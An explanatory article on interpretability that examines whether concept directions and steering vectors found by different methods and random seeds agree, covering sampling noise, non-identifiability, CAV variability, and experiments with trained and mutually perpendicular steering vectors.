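# Do concept directions found with different random seeds agree, and does averaging them help?

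## What is a concept direction, and what does a random seed change?

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as honesty, French text or stripes in a photograph. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes it to the next layer. In Llama 3 8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If the activations on honest text lie, on average, to one side of the activations on dishonest text, then the arrow from the dishonest group to the honest group is a candidate for an honesty direction.

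Concept directions have two main uses. Projecting a new activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation can change what the model does next. Repeating the search with another random seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a run) often gives a different direction, although both uses seem to assume that there is only one.

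The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has roots in word embeddings, which are vectors for single words. In these, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, against 11 in 2023. The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept as a direction, has known counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support, but finding a direction for one concept doesn't guarantee that the next will have one. Whether a direction exists can also depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues cite a network that had learned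 the board game Othello, in which linear classifiers told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy but told "mine" from "yours" with 99% accuracy.

### How researchers obtain a direction

The simplest method, difference of means, subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used it with 144 examples per concept in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, and found it among the best methods for detection.

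A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the totals separate the two groups of examples, and the list of weights is the direction. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a version for image classifiers called the concept activation vector, or CAV. The user supplies pictures of the concept, random pictures serve as the contrast, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between them. Because a randomly chosen set of pictures also produces a CAV, Kim and colleagues trained each CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures and kept only concepts whose scores were consistent.

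The first principal component is the line along which a cloud of activations varies most. Wu and colleagues computed it from the positive examples alone. They also tested a variant called linear artificial tomography (LAT), which pairs activations at random and finds the main line of variation among their differences. A line can be followed either way, so the sign of the resulting vector is arbitrary. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) chooses the sign by a majority vote over labelled examples. Without such a step, two runs could find the same line but produce opposite vectors.

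A steering vector is any vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It can be a difference of means, or gradient descent can produce it directly. For gradient descent, the researcher starts with some initial vector, adds it at a chosen layer, measures how probable the model now makes the desired text, adjusts the vector to raise that probability, and repeats the process with the adjusted vector. Training does not require the vector to resemble the activations that the concept normally produces.

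A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds thousands of directions at once without labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of coefficients z, almost all zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by z. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps z sparse. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and the inputs that activate it, is called a feature. In the main setup of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the SAE rebuilds each activation from 64 of 16,384 features. After training, people or other models work out what each feature stands for.

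All these methods return a list of numbers of the same length, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the lists are different kinds of object. A difference of means is a displacement from one point in the space to another, while a probe's weights are a rule for turning an activation into a number. Stretching the first axis of the space tenfold makes the first entry of the displacement ten times larger, but the first weight of the probe must become ten times smaller to keep giving the same readings. A low similarity between a probe and a difference of means may therefore have nothing to do with chance, so measuring the effect of a seed requires comparing runs of the same method.

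### When are two directions close?

The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v: u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions, and it ignores the vectors' lengths.

In high dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) shows this by taking one of two random unit vectors as the first axis, which makes their cosine the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/d on average and a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine has size 0.016.

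A cosine of 0.3 is therefore about nineteen times the typical chance value, so luck is not a serious explanation for it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) puts the standard deviation of a chance cosine at 0.016 to 0.020 in spaces of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, so anything beyond 0.06 exceeds three standard deviations. Comparing a cosine with chance is a fair test of whether two vectors have something in common, but a very weak test of whether one could replace the other. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.3 are 73 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other keeps 9% of its squared length. A cosine of 0.7 still means an angle of 46 degrees, and 0.9 means 26.

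The chance level also assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is not true of activations. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.75 between two random text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. A difference of means cancels any offset its two groups share, so it mostly avoids this problem. But if a method can only return vectors from about 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, its chance level is 1/√500, or 0.045. Running the method on scrambled data gives a safer baseline. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses such a control, the difference of means between two randomly chosen halves of the examples. Cosines between several such vectors would give the chance level for the activations being studied.

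SAEs need one more step because their features come in no particular order, so feature 12 of one run has no special relation to feature 12 of another. For each feature, Gerasimov and colleagues look up the most similar feature in the other run and count a match if the cosine is at least 0.7. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of other runs in which it has a match. Picking the most similar of 16,384 candidates raises the cosine expected by chance about fourfold, to roughly 0.06 in 4,096 dimensions, still far below 0.7.

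### What can vary between runs

Repeating the search can change the starting weights, the order of the training data, the examples drawn, and the underlying model, if it is retrained too. "Another seed" may refer to any of these changes, and they affect some methods more than others.

| Method | Starting weights | Data order | Examples drawn | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | no | no | yes | yes |
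| First principal component | no | no | yes | yes |
| Logistic probe or CAV with L2 penalty, fully trained | no | no | yes | yes |
| Probe or CAV, training stopped early | if random | yes | yes | yes |
| Steering vector from gradient descent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Computing a difference of means involves no randomness once the examples are fixed, so two people with the same activations will get the same vector. The same is true of an exact principal component, apart from its sign, but a direction found with LAT can still depend on the seed because LAT pairs examples at random.

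The logistic probe does involve training, but every run on the same data that reaches the lowest possible loss must return the same direction. The loss is the average over examples of log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))), where y is +1 or −1 according to the label, plus an L2 penalty λ‖w‖² on the size of the weights. Each logarithmic term is convex in the weights, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The penalty is strictly convex, meaning that its graph lies below that line. If two different weight vectors both reached the lowest possible loss, the vector halfway between them would have a lower loss still, which is a contradiction. There is therefore only one optimum, which *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes as the "unique maximizer" of the penalised likelihood.

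If training finishes and the loss includes a penalty on the weights, two CAVs for one concept can disagree only because of the draw of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau show that this part of the variation shrinks as the number of random examples grows. They also report that the original CAV software defaults to a different linear classifier, fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which visits examples in random order and may stop before reaching the optimum. According to scikit-learn's reference page *sklearn.linear model.LogisticRegression*, the seed only shuffles data for three of the available solvers, and the default solver ignores it. The penalty is needed because, with fewer examples than dimensions, some flat boundary will separate almost any two groups, and an unpenalised loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, without reaching an optimum.

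SAEs have no such guarantee. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two concepts, one along each axis of a plane, and a dictionary with two entries. A perfect solution has one entry for each concept. But training can also stop at a solution where one entry is active for both concepts and points halfway between them, while the other is never active. The total squared error is then 1 instead of 0, yet no small change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone reduces it. The halfway argument fails too. Swapping the two entries of the perfect dictionary gives another perfect dictionary, but halfway between these two dictionaries, both entries lie on the diagonal, so the dictionary no longer separates the two concepts. Tang and colleagues also prove that with more entries than concepts, many solutions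 reach zero error in a simplified form of the loss, and some of them recover none of the true concepts.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated this effect by training every SAE on the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. The features still differed, which they attribute to the many local optima of a non-convex loss. Steering vectors trained by gradient descent have a similar problem, because the vector affects the loss only through all the later layers of the model. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, retrained such vectors with new seeds and found low cosine similarities between them.

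Retraining the underlying model affects every method, and it also makes cosine similarity unreliable for comparing the resulting directions. The 4,096 axes of one model have no fixed relation to those of another, so the cosine between their honesty directions could easily be near zero even if both models represented honesty in the same way. Comparing the directions requires first finding a mapping between the two spaces.

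### Noise, or no single answer

Two runs can disagree because each had too little data. This estimation noise shrinks as the data grow. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space, activations with the concept centre on (1, 0), those without it centre on (0, 0), and individual activations scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. With eight examples in each group, each coordinate of the difference of means is typically off by √(2/8), or 0.5. One run might return (1, 0.5) and another (1, −0.5), which are 53 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.6. With 800 examples in each group, the typical error is 0.05, and the corresponding directions, (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), have a cosine of 0.995.

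Extra dimensions make this worse, because each adds its own error. If the same scatter filled all 4,096 dimensions, two runs with 800 examples on each side would have an expected cosine of about 0.09. Real activations scatter much less evenly, so this figure probably overstates the disagreement. Still, a low cosine by itself does not show that there is no true direction.

Non-identifiability means that several directions fit the evidence equally well, however much of it there is. Suppose every activation with the concept is at (1, 1) and every activation without it is at (0, 0). A probe that uses only the first coordinate and a probe that uses only the second both classify every example correctly, even though their directions are at right angles. More examples at these two points would not distinguish the probes, but examples where the two coordinates differ would.

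A logistic probe with an L2 penalty would return the diagonal here whatever the seed, because spreading the weight evenly over both coordinates gives the smallest penalty for the same predictions. Different runs can therefore agree perfectly even when the penalty, rather than the data, determines the direction.

The other methods have similar problems. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector has the same effect after adding any component that doesn't affect the later layers. For SAEs, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that many dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction. In such cases the evidence may still determine a subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions, such as a plane inside the 4,096 dimensions) without determining a single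 direction within it.

More data can distinguish sampling error from non-identifiability. Ten times as much data should cut the typical error of a difference of means by a factor of about three, but leave a non-identifiable direction just as undetermined. The test is less clear for SAEs because runs can also disagree when one stalls at a poor solution, like the run with the entry that is never active, and fits the data worse than the others.

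## How much does a direction move when the examples are redrawn?

When runs differ only in their examples, as with difference of means or a fully trained CAV with a penalty, using more examples makes the resulting directions more similar. Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how fast this happens for CAVs when the n concept examples stay fixed and only the N random examples used as the contrast are redrawn. This fits common practice, since labelled examples are hard to get and random ones are easy. In Broden, a widely used collection of labelled image concepts, a concept has about 50 examples on average.

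### How the noise in a CAV shrinks

With difference of means, the concept mean is fixed, so all the variation in the direction comes from the mean of the N random activations. Each coordinate of that mean has 1/N times the variance of the same coordinate in a single random activation. Adding up the coordinates gives a total variance of tr(Σ_z)/N, which halves when N doubles. Here Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the random activations, and tr (the trace) is the sum of its diagonal entries. Wenkmann and Garreau use this total variance to measure variability for every kind of CAV.

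The weights of a logistic classifier have no such simple formula, so the paper proves a limit theorem. Let β_N be the weight vector obtained with N random examples, and let β_∞ be the fixed vector it approaches as N grows and n stays fixed. In this limit, the distribution of √N(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a covariance that does not depend on N. The CAVs from different draws are therefore scattered around β_∞, with a spread that shrinks as 1/√N. With one more technical condition, their variance falls as 1/N, as it does for difference of means.

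The theorem requires four assumptions. The random activations must surround the concept mean on all sides, their distribution must not have heavy tails, and the classifier's intercept must fall at a steady rate as the random examples come to outnumber the concept examples. The fourth assumption, which Wenkmann and Garreau call central to their analysis, is that β_N converges to some β_∞. So the theorem shows how fast CAVs approach a limiting direction but assumes that this direction exists. Wenkmann and Garreau checked the assumptions numerically on their own data.

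Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs from separate draws, measured the variability among them, and repeated the procedure ten times. They used four types of data: photographs, census records used to predict income, film reviews, and images fed to models that combine vision and language. Variability fell roughly as 1/N in all four, but the closeness of the fit differed among the three main estimators. They fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where b is a floor that should be zero according to the theorem. The table gives the values of these curves for concepts such as "striped" in an early layer of the image classifier ResNet-50. The hinge loss in the last row is used by the original software's default classifier, a linear support vector machine.

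| Estimator | Variability at N = 10 | Variability at N = 300 | Fitted floor b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Hinge loss | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Using thirty times as many random images cut the variability by a factor of 21 for difference of means, 7 for logistic regression and only 1.6 for the hinge loss. The theorem describes what happens as N goes to infinity, so if the variability levels off in this range, that may only mean that 300 examples are too few for the limit to apply. Random starting weights are an unlikely cause, at least for logistic regression, because the curves barely changed when Wenkmann and Garreau varied those weights on the census data. Whatever the cause, anyone using the default software with a few hundred random images can't rely on the 1/N law.

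Difference of means also takes little compute because it needs no training. On the census data, it gave the lowest variability for any given amount of computing time. A stronger L2 penalty made logistic CAVs more stable, though partly because the penalty pulls every run towards the same answer regardless of the data.

These figures leave out the error from the concept examples. If a second team collects its own concept pictures as well as its own random ones, the variance of a difference of means becomes tr(Σ_z)/N + tr(Σ_x)/n, where Σ_x is the covariance of the concept activations. If the two groups scatter equally and n is 50, going from 50 random examples to infinitely many only halves the variance, and the remaining half shrinks only with more labelled concept pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau varied the size of the concept set in an appendix and found that larger sets generally gave more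 stable CAVs.

### Scores that stay noisy after the direction has settled

Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs to compute a TCAV score (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures whether a concept influences a classifier's decisions. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user computes the gradient of the zebra output with respect to the activation for each zebra picture. The dot product of this gradient with the CAV is the picture's sensitivity, the rate at which the zebra output rises as the activation moves in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures whose sensitivity is positive. A score near 1 means stripes raise the zebra output for almost every picture, and a score of 0.5 means they have no consistent effect.

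A sensitivity is a linear function of the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/N. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in many settings the variance of the score falls at first and then levels off, which they attribute to the score counting only the signs of the sensitivities. If the noise in each sensitivity has a standard deviation of 1/√N, a picture whose sensitivity would settle at 0.1 comes out positive in 84% of runs with 100 random examples and in 98% of runs with 400. A picture whose sensitivity would settle at exactly zero comes out positive half the time, however large N is.

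Every picture in a run uses the same CAV, so a single error in the CAV can flip many such pictures together. Independent flips would average out over a class with hundreds of pictures, but these may not. If a fifth of the zebra pictures are at zero and flip as a group, the score changes by 0.2 between runs.

The size of the effect varies widely. For logistic CAVs in the early ResNet-50 layer, the fitted floor corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the score, which would rarely change a conclusion. The standard deviation is 0.15 for film reviews in one layer of the language model BERT, and between 0.23 and 0.31 for hinge-loss CAVs on the census data. The variation on the census data is large enough that a concept could appear to favour a class in one run and count against it in the next.

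The variance can stay level indefinitely as N grows only if some inputs have a limiting sensitivity of exactly zero. If sensitivities only cluster near zero, the share no larger than the noise shrinks as the noise does, and the variance should eventually fall again. Some of the fitted floors for difference of means are close to zero, so part of the levelling off may be a slow decline that N = 300 is too small to show.

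The remedy is to average scores over several runs. With a budget of R random examples, the user splits them into s separate sets of R/s, computes a CAV and a score from each set, and takes the mean of the s scores. Since the draws are independent, the variance of the mean is the variance of one score divided by s. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this with 2,000 random images split in different ways. If one score from N random examples has variance a/N + b, the mean has variance a/R + b/s. Splitting therefore reduces the floor from b to b/s and leaves the a/R term unchanged. With the fitted values for the early ResNet-50 layer, twenty runs of 100 images give about one sixteenth the variance of one run of 2,000.

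Very small example sets bias the score in a way that the variance does not show. With 25 random examples per run, the picture with a limiting sensitivity of 0.1 comes out positive in only 69% of runs. If every picture in the class were like it, the mean score would settle near 0.69 instead of 1, however many runs were averaged, because noise in the CAVs pulls the score towards 0.5.

Wenkmann and Garreau accordingly make two recommendations. Users who need the direction itself, for steering or for removing a bias, should use difference of means with as many random examples as they can afford. Users who need a TCAV score should average several runs of modest size. (Averaging the vectors instead of the scores is a different operation, with its own algebra.)

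### Steering vectors from fresh examples

The most common steering vectors are also differences of means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many examples they need, using layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question gives a pair of activations, one with the answer that matches the behaviour and one with the answer that does not, and the steering vector is the mean of the differences within pairs. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets of each size tested, from 15 to 150 pairs, and took the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

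These cosines are higher than two research teams should expect if each collects its own pairs. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, and the reference has little noise, whereas two teams with 150 pairs each would both have noisy vectors. Let δ be the true mean difference and V the total variance of a single pair's difference around it. Two independent vectors from m pairs each have an expected cosine of about 1/(1 + V/(m‖δ‖²)). For a dataset that only just reaches 0.95 against the reference with 150 pairs, vectors from two independent sets of 150 would have a cosine of about 0.86. For one that only just reaches 0.9 with 100 pairs, vectors from two independent sets of 100 would have a cosine of about 0.76.

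The number of pairs needed depends on how well the individual pairs agree. Braun found that a single pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets where steering worked best. It was more than four times as long in those where steering worked worst, because differences pointing in many directions largely cancel in the mean. By the same formula, two fresh draws need about 60 pairs each for their vectors to reach a cosine of 0.95 in the first case, and nearly 300 in the second. The vectors for the behaviours that are hardest to steer therefore also depend most on the draw.

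Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, ran a resampling test on a more elaborate kind of steering vector, built from the features of ready-made SAEs at four layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Their method links two features at neighbouring layers if they are active on the same prompts and their directions have a cosine above 0.10. It keeps the 30 links most specific to the target behaviour and averages the directions of the features in those links, which gives one steering vector per layer. For the test, the researchers redrew the prompts from fixed pools with two seeds.

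| Behaviour | Overlap of selected links | Cosine of steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.97 |

Overlap means the number of links found in both runs divided by the number found in either. With 30 links per run, an overlap of 0.58 means the runs share 22 links. The vectors agree better than the links because each vector is an average over many features, so swapping a few features changes the vector little. The effect on the model's behaviour was also nearly the same for both seeds.

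Two seeds are very few, and another test in the same paper is less reassuring. Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target prompts and replaced only the contrast prompts with new ones of the same kind. The cosine with the original vector was 0.94 for toxicity but only 0.45 for sycophancy. The 0.45 is hard to reconcile with the 0.97 in the table, where both sets of prompts changed. At the least, 0.97 should not be taken as typical for sycophancy.

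### What more examples cannot fix

More examples bring each run closer to its limit, but two procedures can have different limits. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, some of which added an instruction or a few worked examples. When the prompt had an instruction and no answer filled in, ten pairs were enough for most datasets to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector. The same was true when the prompt had both an instruction and worked examples. Yet the vectors from these two types of prompt had a cosine of at most 0.44 with each other, and sampling error is far too small to explain that. All seven types steered the model about equally well on average, so none was clearly the right one.

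The choice of contrast examples also affects the direction. When Saadatinia and colleagues replaced their contrast prompts with Wikipedia articles or general web text, the new vectors had a cosine similarity with the originals of 0.60 to 0.65 for toxicity and about 0.34 for sycophancy. The new toxicity vectors still worked, but the sycophancy vectors had no effect. The sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions, so contrasting them with ordinary prose mostly picks out the format.

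Wenkmann and Garreau cite similar results for image classifiers. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different probe datasets (the labelled pictures that define the concept). Nicolson and colleagues (2025) found that CAVs for the same concept are inconsistent across layers and can depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

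Even with the examples and the layer fixed, the choice of estimator can change the limit. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) explain this with a two-dimensional model in *Navigating Neural Space*. Activations with the concept centre on (1, 0) and those without it on (0, 0), so only the first coordinate carries the concept. Each coordinate has independent noise with variance 0.1. A second source of noise, with variance 0.5, adds the same amount to both coordinates. This shared noise might be the picture's brightness, which is unrelated to the concept.

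The difference of means converges to (1, 0) because noise with mean zero drops out of both averages. A logistic classifier does better by giving the second coordinate a negative weight. The second coordinate doesn't depend on the concept, but it shares noise with the first, so subtracting a multiple of it removes some of that noise. With weights (1, w), the gap between the two groups' average readings is 1 for any w, while the variance of a reading is 0.6 + 2(0.5)w + 0.6w². The variance falls from 0.6 at w = 0 to a minimum of 0.18 at w = −0.5/0.6, or about −0.83. With a threshold halfway between the groups, the classifier is right 88% of the time, compared with 74% for the difference of means.

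The two methods converge to (1, 0) and (1, −0.83), which are 40 degrees apart (cosine 0.77). Even a million examples would only make the estimate of this angle more precise.

The penalty on the weights also changes the limit. If the random activations are normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ_z, Wenkmann and Garreau's equations for the limiting CAV reduce to β_∞ = (Σ_z + (λ/n)I)⁻¹(x̄ − μ), where x̄ is the mean of the concept examples, λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The CAV points along the difference of means when λ/n is large, because the identity matrix dominates, and corrects fully for correlated noise when λ/n is small. In the example above, the angle between the CAV and the difference of means is 40 degrees without a penalty, 17 degrees at λ/n = 1 and 3 degrees at λ/n = 10. Because the limit depends on λ/n, two teams that use the same software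 settings but have 50 and 500 concept pictures are estimating slightly different vectors.

Wenkmann and Garreau report that the different estimators gave very similar CAVs, whereas Pahde and colleagues found clear differences. The papers may seem to conflict partly because the similarity between estimators depends on the penalty, the scaling of the activations and how strongly the noise is correlated.

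Pahde and colleagues also tested real image classifiers with concepts they could insert, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They treated the change in activation when the timestamp was added as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three of their datasets, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine were. As in the two-dimensional example, the support vector machine separated the two groups better. This measure suits the difference of means because the true direction is also a difference between activations, but it is the right measure for anyone who wants to know what adding the concept does to the network.

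The choice also affects TCAV scores. In another two-dimensional test, Pahde and colleagues built a model whose output does not depend on the concept. The difference of means correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, whereas the classifier's weights gave a positive or negative sensitivity depending on the angle of the noise. Averaging over many runs would make that incorrect sensitivity look more certain.

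Pahde and colleagues recommend using the classifier's weights to detect whether a concept is present. The weights may lose their advantage over difference of means in small samples, because the classifier has to learn how the noise is correlated across thousands of dimensions. That may be why difference of means did so well at detection in AxBench.

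## Do steering vectors trained by gradient descent agree across seeds?

With difference of means, using more examples makes the directions from separate runs more similar. Steering vectors trained by gradient descent can still point in very different directions, even when they are trained on the same examples and steer the model equally well. The direct evidence comes from only a few experiments.

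Training adjusts only the added vector v, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Given M prompts x_i with target texts y_i, it lowers the loss

L(v) = −(1/M) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, v),

where p(y_i | x_i, v) is the probability of the target text when v is added. Working backwards through the later layers gives the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each entry of v.

### Five runs for one function

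Wang and colleagues trained such vectors on Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google. In one task, they gave a numerical function such as 3x + 2 a meaningless six-letter codename and trained on examples of its inputs and outputs, adding the vector only at the codename's tokens. They then tested the model on kinds of questions that were not in the training examples, such as describing the function in words. The vectors did at least as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices.

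The trained vectors for this task had very low cosine similarity with the difference of means, an obvious guess at what they should be. If "abcdef" stands for division by four, the difference of means is the average activation on "divide_by_four" minus that on "abcdef". It also steers well in early layers, but a function's trained vector was no closer to that function's difference of means than to those of other functions.

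Wang and colleagues trained the vector for one function five times with different seeds. They describe the cosines between the resulting vectors as "appreciably low". By contrast, most of Braun's difference-of-means vectors had a cosine above 0.9 with their reference after only 100 pairs.

Agreement may be higher on other tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to choose consistently between risky and safe options. For this task, *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* reports a cosine of about 0.5 between a directly trained vector and the vector that LoRA had in effect learned to add. This is far above chance, though it compares two training methods rather than two seeds. The directly trained vectors were harder to interpret. For the safe option, the output words that the LoRA vector boosted most included "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages, while fewer of the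 directly trained vectors' top words related to risk or safety.

### What the starting vector leaves behind

Some of the disagreement may be left over from the vectors' initial values. Suppose v has two entries and only the first affects the output, with a loss of (v₁ − 1)². The gradient for the second entry is zero, so training never changes it. A run that starts at (0, 1) ends at (1, 1), and a run that starts at (0, −1) ends at (1, −1). Both reach a loss of zero, but their vectors are perpendicular. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 0).

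Wang and colleagues started each run from a random vector of length 1 and didn't use weight decay, which would have steadily shrunk what remained of that vector. If every run added the same learned part of length L to its own random start, the cosine between two runs would be about L²/(1 + L²). The cosine would be 0.2 for L = 0.5, 0.5 for L = 1 and 0.9 for L = 3. The random starts could therefore explain a lot of the disagreement if the vectors grew little in training, but hardly any of it if they grew severalfold.

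The optimiser can add to the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used a version of Adam, which rescales each entry's step according to the size of its recent gradients. So an entry that barely affects the loss can still move a long way, in a direction that depends on which examples came first.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) separates the starting point from what training adds.

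*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* studies image generation. Reinforcement learning had made a version of the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium better at drawing legible text. Steering vectors trained with different seeds and added to the original model gave nearly the same gains as one another. Two vectors, one trained starting from zero and the other from a precomputed mean vector, also gave nearly the same gain, but their cosine similarity was only 0.33.

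The second fit started from the mean vector and stayed close to it, with a cosine of 0.97 after training. But the change that training made to it had a cosine of 0.90 with the vector trained from zero. Training had thus added almost the same direction in both cases, and the final vectors differed mainly because one still contained its starting vector. Subtracting the starting vector from the final vector in each of Wang and colleagues' five runs before comparing them would show whether the same is true of those runs.

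### Trained vectors and differences of means

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares trained vectors with differences of means in three language models. The prompts contained a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor, and the vectors were meant to make the model mention the hint in its written reasoning. One vector was trained with target texts that mentioned the specific hint, and the other with a single target text in which the model resolves to consider any hints in the problem. The two differences of means came from the model's own answers and from template sentences.

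| Cosine similarity | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two differences of means | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Between the two trained vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Between a trained vector and a difference of means (largest size) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The trained vectors are somewhat similar to each other, even though their targets differ, but have almost no similarity to the differences of means. The paper concludes that similar behaviour does not require a shared direction. The evidence for similar behaviour is weaker than it looks, because the cosines come from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which steering had little effect. With the professor's hint, the difference of means raised the share of answers mentioning the hint by only 6 percentage points in Gemma-3 12B, with a margin of error of 9 points. On another question set, MMLU,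 all four methods raised the share by 24 to 28 points in the same model, so cosines between the MMLU vectors would be a better test.

### Eight hundred perpendicular vectors for code

Two vectors can be perpendicular and still have the same effect on a model. In a 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model whose activations have 2,048 numbers, researchers found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that make the model write code.

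The experimenter began with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8, then trained a second vector to produce the same average activation at layer 16 as the first on one prompt. After every training step, the experimenter removed the new vector's component along the first, which kept the two perpendicular. A third vector had to be perpendicular to both, and so on.

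A 2,048-dimensional space can hold at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular vectors, and the procedure produced 1,558 before the new vectors shrank to nothing. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in other languages, and they also worked on prompts outside training. Later vectors were less reliable, and most of those after about the thousandth did not produce code.

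The procedure forced these 800 vectors apart, whereas ordinary runs with independent seeds could end up close together. The experiment shows that training can find very different vectors with similar effects, but not how often changing the seed would produce such a vector.

### Could all of them contain one true direction?

One explanation is that the model has a single direction for code and each of the 800 vectors contains a little of it. The vectors are orthogonal, so they can serve as 800 of the space's 2,048 axes. The squares of a unit vector's coordinates along all the axes add up to 1, so the squared cosines between the code direction and the 800 vectors add up to at most 1. If the cosines are all the same size, each is at most about 0.035, the square root of 1/800. Some could be larger, but only if others were smaller.

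A cosine of 0.035 is only 1.6 times the typical chance value of 0.022 in this space. But the perpendicular vectors reached a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and 20 × 0.035 gives a push of 0.7 along the true direction. The original would give the same push if its cosine with the true direction were 0.1. When the experimenter shrank some of the perpendicular vectors to length 7, which would cut their push to 0.25, they stopped producing code. The lengths are therefore compatible with a single true direction, and so is the finding that averages of the vectors still produced code when scaled back up.

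The explanation also implies two odd predictions. A vector pointing exactly along the true direction should produce code at a length of only 0.7, a tenth of the original's. About one in twenty random vectors of length 20 should also work, because their components along the true direction would have a standard deviation of 0.44 and so would exceed 0.7 about that often. Both predictions would be easy to test.

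It also requires the other 99.9% of each vector's squared length to have little effect. Tests on GPT-2, an older language model, make this more plausible. Adding vectors in completely random directions affected the output much less than adding random vectors that matched the spread of real activations, so many directions may have little influence on what a model writes.

### Other explanations for the code vectors

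The model might instead represent code redundantly. A concept that appears alongside many others could have several directions, so that the model can use whichever interferes least with the rest of the activation. If so, common concepts should have more working vectors than rare ones. But 800 directions for one concept would take up 39% of the dimensions at that layer, which seems far more than the model would need for redundancy.

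The long vectors might also push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Small, carefully chosen changes to a photograph can make an image classifier give a wrong label, and a steering vector could act on the later layers in a similar way. The vectors' lengths fit this explanation, but training did not penalize length, so shorter perpendicular vectors might exist. The vectors also worked on new prompts, which is some evidence against the explanation. One could test it directly by having the model write code without steering and measuring whether its activations have unusually large components along these vectors.

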